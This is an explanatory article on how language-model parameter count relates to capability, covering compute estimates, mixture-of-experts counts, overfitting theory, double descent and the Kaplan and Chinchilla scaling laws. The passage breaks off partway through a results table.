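# Parameter count and language-model capability: what size predicts, and how far better data and training can improve small models

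## What parameters, training data and compute are

A large language model is a neural network, which is essentially a long series of multiplications and additions. It takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A chatbot writes its answers by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and running the computation again. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learns, most of which multiply its input. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the predictions. The number of parameters is usually written N, and a model with "8B" in its name has 8 billion of them.

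Parameter count, N, has become the common shorthand for how powerful a model is. It is a single number, and outsiders can check it for open-weight models, whose parameters the public can download. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) write in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that N has a strong relationship to the quality of a model's output, but add that this depends. That qualification matters in practice because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same N with better data and training.

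### How a parameter count arises

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer first replaces each piece of text with a list of numbers, taken from a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The list's length is the model's width. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts consist mostly of matrices, which are rectangular grids of parameters. Vocabulary size, width and number of layers therefore determine most of the parameter count.

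Stoltz and colleagues add up the parameters in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a width of 768 and 12 layers, and it accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time.

- The tables hold one row per vocabulary entry and one per position: (50,257 + 1,024) × 768 = 39,383,808.
- Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 and two feed-forward matrices of 768 × 3,072, which comes to 12 × 768², or 7,077,888. Minor terms add 9,984. Twelve such layers hold 85,054,464.
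- A last normalising step adds 1,536.

The total is 124,439,808, which is rounded to "124M". Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of parameters in them, while doubling the width quadruples it. A model with 34 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.8 billion parameters in its layers. Separate input and output tables for a vocabulary of 128,000 add about another billion, bringing the total to about 8 billion. Newer designs change individual terms, but the sum works the same way.

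A parameter count can include or exclude the vocabulary tables. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) excluded them from N because this made the relation between size and performance much cleaner. By their definition, the model above has 85 million parameters rather than 124 million. The choice matters a good deal for small models with large vocabularies. One of the models in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) has 1.01 billion parameters, about 394 million of them in its two vocabulary tables.

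### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or frequent fragments of words, and rare words usually break into several. The training corpus of Kaplan and colleagues had 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens that a developer trains a model on, and it has grown since then. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest current model on 33 trillion tokens. That is roughly 1,400 times as many as in Kaplan and colleagues' corpus.

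Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The loss for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and the loss on a text is the average over all its tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. Lower is better, and the loss that matters is the one on text that the developers kept out of training. Losses of models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable, because the average depends on how the text is divided into tokens.

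Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of general text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower material: instructions with good answers, worked solutions, or tasks on which a program or another model scores the attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. Post-training adjusts the parameters but normally adds none, so it can change what a model does without changing N. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, post-training accounts for a growing part of recent progress. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the parameters of Mistral Large 4 after three more weeks of training, which had raised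 its scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

Such scores come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with desired outputs and a rule for marking answers. One example is a set of school mathematics problems, each marked right or wrong on its final number.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. For a plain transformer there is a simple estimate:

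C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The backward pass then works out in which direction to adjust the parameters. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, explains that for a single matrix this pass computes both how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, which is needed to adjust the layers below, and how it depends on the parameters themselves. Each of these calculations takes another 2 operations per parameter, which brings the total to 6.

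Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 5,600 days, and a thousand such machines running at full speed would need about 5.6 days.

The same amount of compute could also train a model with 4 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. To predict which of the two models would have the lower loss, researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. The estimate also implies that if two models are trained on the same text and one has four times as many parameters, the larger one uses four times as much compute. If the larger model performs better, this comparison alone doesn't show whether the extra parameters or the extra compute made the difference.

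The formula leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare positions in the text with one another, which grows with the text's length. This was reasonable for the models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, because these comparisons typically took less than 10% of the total computation. But they are too large a share to ignore for texts of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes attention as the dominant bottleneck at extreme lengths, and much of the model's new design is meant to make attention more efficient.

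### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Everything so far assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token (except in the input table, where it looks up only one row). Many of the largest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single feed-forward network in each layer with many, called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token. Such a model has a total parameter count and a smaller active count, which includes only the parameters used for a given token.

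DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, has 61 layers with 384 such experts in each. In each layer, every token goes through 6 of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for each token.

Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones for Mistral Large 4, along with a separate 1.6-billion-parameter part for reading images. DeepSeek's model has half again as many total parameters, but Mistral's has some 6% more active ones. All the parameters have to sit in memory even though most are idle at any moment, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out, so the total determines what hardware can hold the model. The active count is a rough guide to the arithmetic per token.

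When training compute is estimated as 6ND, N must be the active parameter count. *NITP* (2026), a paper on pre-training methods, applies the factor of 6 only to parameters used in the forward computation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this gives roughly 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²), or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times too much.

Researchers can vary one count while holding the other fixed. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes a series of models that all have 81.8 million active parameters but range from 81.8 million to 764.6 million total parameters. A graph of their performance against "size" would look very different depending on whether size meant active or total parameters.

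Even the active count depends on whether the input table is included. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) presents a model for Indian languages with 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active without the input table and 3.75 billion with it. Published totals also vary slightly. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in the technical report and 285 billion in the model card from DeepSeek (2026). The company's older V3 design has 671 billion in DeepSeek's own table and 685 billion in an article by The Decoder, a technology news site, probably because some counts include an auxiliary module. Differences of a few per cent, unlike a factor of 33, hardly matter for capability.

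### Quantisation

A parameter is a decimal number, which a computer rounds to fit a fixed number of bits. Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The small GPT-2 used 32 bits per parameter, which takes about 0.5 gigabytes, and at 8 bits it needs about 0.125 gigabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is too much for an ordinary consumer graphics card, but it fits at 4 bits, where it takes 4 gigabytes.

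Quantising to 4 bits introduces rounding error, since 4 bits can distinguish at most 16 values. This may make the output worse, though Stoltz and colleagues note that it need not, and some methods leave the output nearly unchanged. DeepSeek prepared V4 for quantisation in post-training, so that most of its experts' parameters run at 4 bits. Quantisation doesn't change N, so two downloads labelled "8B" can differ fourfold in memory and somewhat in quality.

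### What "size predicts capability" can mean

The claim can be about models in a single family that differ in size but otherwise had the same training, models from different makers at about the same time, or models from different years. People often switch between these comparisons, even though they can give different answers. DeepSeek's own measurements of three of its base models, all under the same test settings, show that the answers can differ.

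| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use libraries) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

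V4-Flash and V4-Pro are close to a family in the strict sense, with much the same design and 32 and 33 trillion training tokens respectively. V4-Pro, the larger model, had about four times the compute by the formula above, and it scores higher on 22 of the 24 benchmarks that *DeepSeek-V4* compares. V4-Flash scores higher than the older V3.2 on 17 of the 24, with less than half as many total parameters and about a third as many active ones. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. The same measurements therefore support both "larger is better" and "a smaller model beat a larger one" without contradiction.

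Models from different makers differ in more ways at once than models from the same maker. The Decoder gives 1.1 trillion total parameters for Kimi K2.6 and 754 billion for GLM-5.1, two other Chinese open-weight models. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.1, but DeepSeek itself rates V4-Pro, in its strongest reasoning mode, as only level with both models on public tests of agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Comparisons of this kind also leave out most of the leading commercial models, because their makers do not disclose their sizes.

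"Capability" is as loose a term as "size". One can observe it only indirectly, through the loss, benchmark scores, or how well a model does a piece of actual work, and these measures can give different results. The loss is precise, but it averages over every token, including many that are trivial to predict, and a small change in it may not affect performance on any particular task. Different benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. In the table, V3.2 comes last of the three on one programming test and first on the other. How models compare on actual work also depends on the task. With a large reasoning budget, V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on several agent benchmarks but falls behind on the harder tasks. According to heise online, the International AI Safety Report describes general-purpose models that handle complex problems but fail at counting objects. For this reason, Stoltz and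 colleagues advise researchers to label a sample of their own material by hand and test the model on it, rather than choose a model by its published scores alone.

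## The overfitting warning from statistics and why large models escape it

Statisticians have long warned that a model with too many parameters overfits and so predicts badly, but language models mostly train under conditions where this warning hardly applies. A model with that much freedom can fit the accidents of its training examples along with the pattern behind them, and the accidents don't recur in new data. By this reasoning, a network with a trillion parameters should be close to useless, and a small model should often be the safer choice. The mathematics is correct, but it proves less than people usually conclude from it.

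### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Suppose ten measurements lie close to a straight line, each slightly off because of noise. A fitted line has two parameters and will pass near all ten points. A degree-nine polynomial has ten parameters and can pass exactly through every point, but it may swing wildly between them, so that the next measurement lands far from the curve.

To make this precise, imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and fitting the same kind of model to each. At a given input, the average of all these models' predictions may differ from the true value. That difference is the bias. The predictions also scatter around their own average, and the mean square of the scatter is the variance. Then

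expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part that no model can predict. If the true value is 10 and the fitted models predict 8 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1, which makes 5 plus the noise.

Extra parameters usually lower a model's bias, because it can fit more complicated patterns, and raise its variance, because it also fits the noise. As parameters increase, the error on new examples (the test error) should therefore fall and then rise again, in a U shape. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error will typically do poorly on new data.

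### What the capacity bound proves

In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned part of this intuition into a theorem. Their measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, describes a class of functions, such as all those that one network can compute with different parameter settings. A class "shatters" a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, it contains a function that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways, provided the points don't lie in a row, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

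Write d for the VC dimension and n for the number of training examples, drawn independently from one source. In its usual form, the theorem limits the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate on new data:

gap ≤ C·√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every function in the class at once, including the one training selects. Leaving C and δ aside, the bound on the gap is 10 percentage points when d = 100 and n = 10,000 examples, and 20 points when d = 400. Once d reaches n, the bound is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

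Neural networks easily pass that point. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) puts the VC dimension of these networks, a common type, at roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers times a logarithmic factor. VC theory therefore gives no useful guarantee for a network with a million parameters trained on 50,000 images.

Such a network may still predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that finite capacity is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of data. A class without that guarantee may still do well on the data that actually occur. The theorem also limits only the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate on new data. A class that is too simple can have an error rate of 40% on both, so it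 predicts poorly even though the gap is zero.

Capacity also differs from parameter count. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can pass above or below any number of suitably placed points, in any combination. Conversely, a short list of very complicated functions has a low VC dimension. In ordinary networks, capacity does grow with N, but N alone does not determine it.

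### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment with images made this a pressing problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the correct training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. They then trained standard networks on this data without changing any settings. Because the labels no longer had any relation to the images, the networks could reduce their training error only by memorizing each image's label.

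The table gives their accuracies in per cent. These runs used neither data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images) nor weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). An "MLP" is a plain network with no special structure for images.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
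| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The Inception network has a gap of about 14 points on the true labels and 90 on the random ones. Its size, design and training method are the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference on its own. The table also shows that a network with a larger N can do worse on test images. The largest of the four networks gets 52% of them right, while Inception, with slightly fewer parameters, gets 86%.

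Training can reach functions that fit pure noise, as the random labels show. This counts against the idea that a network's effective capacity is much smaller than its nominal capacity because training only reaches simple functions. Even on ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, doesn't explain the good results either. Adding both data augmentation and weight decay raised the smaller Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

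Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels instead of jumping to chance level. The networks had memorized the wrong labels and still learned much of the pattern in the correct ones.

### Double descent

If a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict new data well, the U-shaped curve is incomplete. Belkin and colleagues proposed that it is only the left half of a longer curve. As parameters increase, test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe, up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit all its training data. Beyond that threshold the error falls again, so the curve is called double descent.

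In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits. The network produces ten outputs for each digit, one for each possible answer, so a perfect fit should need about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters. With 784 inputs, a network reaches that size with only about 50 hidden units. Belkin and colleagues observed the threshold for a perfect fit there, and wider networks did better.

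The effect was stronger in a simpler model that combined randomly chosen wave functions and learned only the weight of each. With 10,000 training digits and 10,000 waves, it had no predictive ability. Adding enough waves lowered the error below the bottom of the original U, and the best result came in the limit of infinitely many waves.

Their explanation is that a larger class of functions contains more that fit the data perfectly, and some of these are smoother. When they fitted ten points with 40 random features, the scaled size of the weights was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the curve through the same points looked smoother.

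Nakkiran and colleagues showed double descent in modern deep networks in 2019. According to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), which builds on that work, the peak occurs where models can only just fit the training set. More data moves this point to larger models, so a network that was past the peak can end up at the peak and perform worse. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found the peak most prominent when they added wrong labels, and weaker when they stopped training early. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates double descent under the conditions that favour it, with 15% of the labels wrong and up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

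Not everyone accepts parameter count as the right horizontal axis. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for several of the simpler methods, the curve becomes an ordinary U when plotted against effective parameters. The 2023 analysis doesn't cover deep networks.

### A worked case: least squares

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the whole curve for linear regression. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of p features, and the weights are its parameters. The true value is also a weighted sum of those features, plus noise of variance s². The features are isotropic, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The signal strength r² is the sum of the squared true weights. With n training examples, g = p/n is the number of parameters per example.

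Below g = 1, one set of weights gives the smallest training error. Above it, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and Hastie and colleagues take the one with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks, arrives at this solution if it starts from zero. As p and n grow in a fixed ratio, the excess error (the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) approaches

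- s²·g/(1 − g) for g below 1
- r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g above 1

The term with r² is squared bias and the terms with s² are variance. Setting s² = 1 gives the following values.

| g | Squared bias (r² = 5) | Variance | Excess error (r² = 5) | Excess error (r² = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 10.09 |
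| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 1.01 |

For comparison, a model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of r², so 5 or 1.

At the peak, there are about as many unknown weights as equations. Essentially only one set of weights comes close to fitting the data, and it has to fit the noise too. Some combinations of features barely vary in the sample, so the weights on those combinations must become huge to fit any noise there. In new examples the same combinations vary normally, and the huge weights produce large errors. When r² = 5, the squares of the true weights sum to 5. By the formulas for the norm, the sum for the fitted weights is about 14 at g = 0.9 and 14.5 at g = 1.1, then falls to 3.5 at g = 2 and 0.6 at g = 10.

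Past the peak, adding features spreads the same fit over many small weights, which reduces the variance. But n examples can determine the weights in only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero. The model therefore loses a share 1 − 1/g of the signal, where g = p/n, and this bias grows with g.

With r² = 5, the excess error after the peak falls to a minimum of 3.47 at g ≈ 1.8, then rises towards 5. That minimum is far above the excess error of 0.11 at g = 0.1, on the other side of the peak. In this setting the best ratio is below 1 for all values of r² and s². Double descent alone is therefore not a reason to add parameters. The second minimum may be lower or higher than the first, depending on the problem.

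The same table shows how more data can increase the error. With the number of parameters fixed at 1,000, g is 2 and the excess error is 3.5 at 500 examples. At 1,111 examples, g is 0.9 and the excess error rises to 9. It takes 2,000 examples to bring the excess error down to 1.

Large models do better under other assumptions. If the true answer depends on features that the model lacks, adding features can lower the bias as well, and the lowest error overall can occur above g = 1. Hastie and colleagues also studied features that are all noisy readings of a few hidden quantities. Each new feature then adds information about those quantities, and for natural choices of the settings the error keeps falling as g increases without limit. They consider this the case that resembles neural networks. They also found that ridge regression, which adds a well-tuned penalty on large weights, has lower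 error than the minimum-norm solution at every g in the isotropic case and avoids the spike, so someone who tunes the penalty well may never see double descent.

The link between linear regression and real networks holds only for networks so wide that training hardly moves their parameters from their starting values, whereas most networks learn their own features as they train.

### When fitting noise does no harm

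In the isotropic example at g = 10, the model fits all the noise in its training data, yet the noise adds only 0.11 to its error. Nearly all of the error comes from the lost signal. If the signal lay in a few strong directions that the examples could determine, the model might fit its training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict well.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. Up to a constant factor, the harm from noise is the noise variance times

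k/n + n/R

where k is the number of strong directions and R measures how many weak directions remain and how evenly the variation spreads over them. Take 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, all equally weak. Then k/n is 0.01 and n/R is 0.01, so the noise adds on the order of 2% of its variance to the error. The solution has hidden the noise in directions that hardly affect any prediction. With only 2,000 weak directions, n/R would be 0.5 and the fit would no longer be harmless.

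In this setting, overparametrisation (having more parameters than examples) is necessary, because the number of unimportant directions must far exceed the sample size. But it isn't sufficient, since the total variation in those directions must also be small compared with the sample size, or the signal gets distorted. Bartlett and colleagues proved this only for linear regression, and their proof doesn't establish whether the same mechanism explains the behaviour of deep networks.

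### Soft preferences for simple solutions

Some researchers took these findings to mean that statistics needed a new theory of generalisation, or why a model does well on new examples. Wilson (2025) disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that the effects also occur in other kinds of model and that decades-old theory can explain them.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of very high degree with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the model fits the line, because that is the perfect fit with the smallest penalty. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers to fit the noise too. The model has many more parameters than it usually needs and still generalises well on structured data, the same combination that seemed paradoxical in networks. The penalty is an example of what he calls a soft inductive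 bias, a preference for some functions over others that rules none out.

The theory that he has in mind replaces the capacity of the class with a weight for each function. Before seeing the data, choose a prior P(h), which assigns every candidate function h a share of a total of 1. For an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

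One natural prior gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. Under this prior, if a trained model compresses to b bits, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly b × 0.69, so the bound depends on how far the model compresses rather than on its number of parameters. With 50,000 examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points requires compressing the model to about 1,400 bits. The raw parameters of the smallest network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment take up nearly 39 million bits at 32 bits each. Still, researchers have obtained useful bounds with refined versions of this method. Wilson cites a 2022 result for a model with millions of parameters, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 with 95% confidence.

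Wilson also offers a reason why larger networks do better. More parameters make a network more flexible, but they also seem to strengthen its bias toward compressible solutions. As a network grows, parameter settings where small changes barely worsen the fit make up a larger share of all the settings that fit the data, and these settings compress well. When researchers drew parameters at random until they fit the data, the solutions generalised competitively, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. Wilson concedes that it is still an open question why larger models have the stronger bias.

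Sterkenburg and colleagues replied to this line of argument in August 2026. They point out that classical theory connects the simplicity of a class of functions to generalisation without assuming which functions are likely to be true. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this to generalisation in the same way. Whether a function is simple also depends on the language used to describe it. Bounds like Wilson's do hold for individual models, but they are tight only if models that compress well under the chosen prior also fit the data. That is an assumption about the data, and appealing to Occam's razor doesn't justify it.

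The reply seems right about explanation, but it does not refute Wilson's bound. One can check after training that a particular network compresses and so has a guarantee, but why real images and texts suit compressible functions remains unexplained. The dispute matters less for the question of size, because both sides reject the parameter count as a measure of complexity.

### One pass over the text

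All these puzzles concern models that train on a limited dataset many times, until they fit it perfectly. A large language model normally trains on most of its pre-training text only once, so it has no fixed set of examples to fit ever more closely. Because it predicts the tokens in each fresh batch before training on them, the loss on that batch measures how well it predicts new text.

Such models also usually have fewer parameters than training tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 21 training tokens per parameter, even counting all its parameters. In the least-squares example, that corresponds to a g of about 0.05, far to the left of the peak, although the analogy is loose. Wilson himself says that many language models are not overparametrised. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about image models in 2018. They noted that fitting a million images in a thousand categories perfectly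 might take a billion parameters, more than many networks of the time had, so the classical curve described those networks better. A language model should need even more parameters for a perfect fit, because it chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step.

Large language models sit on the first downward slope of the classical curve. They have so much training data that variance is small and adding parameters mainly reduces bias, so even the classical theory predicts that a larger model should do better. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models' loss changes with size, and suggests early stopping and the training method as possible reasons.

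The practical limit in this situation is compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula for dividing compute between parameters and tokens assumes the model sees every token exactly once.

### Repeated text

That assumption weakens when text runs out. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, so data will become the limiting factor. Medical text, mathematics, high-quality code and text in languages other than English are already in very short supply. The obvious remedy is to train on the same text again.

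Early results showed that repetition can do damage out of proportion to its share of the data. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes experiments in which 10% of the training data was repeated text. The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions, where the models began to memorise that text. When 90% of the data was repeated between 100 and 10,000 times, the loss fell, rose and fell again during training. This was double descent in a language model, and it appeared once part of the data had become a small fixed set that the model could fit perfectly.

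Muennighoff and colleagues studied the milder case in which the whole corpus repeats a few times. Their *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that several epochs are beneficial, with diminishing returns. Up to four were close to lossless for their models and data, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the result, and after that the gains from more compute shrank quickly. Their formula replaces the number of tokens with an effective number, in which the value of each further repetition decays exponentially:

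effective tokens = U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* a constant fitted to the experiments. If R* were 15, for example, four epochs on the same text would be worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and further repetition could never raise the total above 16. The same experiments suggested that adding computer code to the text could double the effective amount of data again.

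Under this formula, repeated text can become worthless but never harmful. Later work that used more compute per token found that it can be harmful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how a developer should train a model with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. It starts with models of 300 million parameters, already more than the number of distinct tokens. Additional epochs lowered the loss at first, but too many made the models overfit and the loss rise. Adding parameters helped little, even with the number of epochs tuned for each size. A tenfold increase lowered the loss by less than 0.1, which means the typical probability of the correct token rose by at most about a tenth, and eventually larger models did worse.

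The U-shaped curve returns when a model makes many passes over limited text, and the old remedies help again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that heavy regularisation and ensembling keep improving results well past the point where ordinary training overfits. Ensembling means training several models and averaging their predictions, which cancels some of the scatter between them and so lowers the variance without requiring any single model to be simpler.

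*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the case where only distinct text is scarce from the one Muennighoff and colleagues studied, where compute is also limited. When only distinct text is scarce, the aim is to find the lowest loss each model size can reach with the best settings for everything else, including the number of epochs and the strength of regularisation. A researcher who used one fixed recipe for all sizes could wrongly blame the number of parameters for harm caused by poor regularisation.

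*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026) adds that the best loss achievable with repeated data also depends on the batch size, the amount of text processed between parameter updates. It also finds that the best recipe for unlimited compute may need an impractical number of updates. More machines can't entirely remove the delay, because each update has to wait for the one before. The experiments used dense models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and 0.333 to 3 billion distinct tokens, thousands of times less text than the largest current models train on. According to the paper, mixture-of-experts models could well change its conclusions.

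## Experiments that vary model size and the amount of data

To measure the effect of size when fresh text is plentiful, researchers train many models with the same recipe, changing only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. They fit a curve to the final losses of the small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that the models must usually belong to one family, with the same architecture and source of training data. If two such models are trained on the same number of tokens and one has a lower loss, the difference comes from size.

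### The 2020 scaling law

At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the vocabulary tables, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For models that had enough data and trained almost until they stopped improving, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameter count, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Loss therefore falls predictably but slowly, and halving it would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Loss follows a similar law for the amount of data, D, with an exponent of 0.095. If either N or D stays fixed while the other grows, the returns diminish.

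"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also varied the shape of the network while keeping the parameter count, N, almost constant. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This is probably the best argument for using N as a summary of a model, because it shows that within one training recipe, the number of parameters matters much more than their arrangement.

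Kaplan and colleagues then asked which model size gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, C. Larger models reached any given loss with fewer tokens, and the best size grew as C^0.73, while the amount of data grew as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer should make the model 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens.

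### Chinchilla

DeepMind's own researchers soon concluded that all these models were too large for the amount of compute used to train them. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute.

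First, they trained each size for four different lengths of time and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving every model as many tokens as the budget allowed. On a graph of loss against size, each budget traces a valley. Models on the left are too small, and those on the right have seen too little text. The bottoms of the valleys grew as C^0.49. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

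L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never completely predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. This method gave an exponent of 0.46.

All three results contradict the earlier advice and suggest that, with 100 times the compute, a developer should make the model about 10 times larger and train it on about 10 times as much text. In practice, this became a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. By the first method, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as were used for GPT-3.

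### Why the two studies disagreed

The contradiction was puzzling because both teams had measured carefully and found clean curves. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) started from a close copy of the 2020 set-up and changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. The best model size grows as C raised to the exponent shown.

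| Set-up | Exponent | Range of the best ratio of tokens to parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
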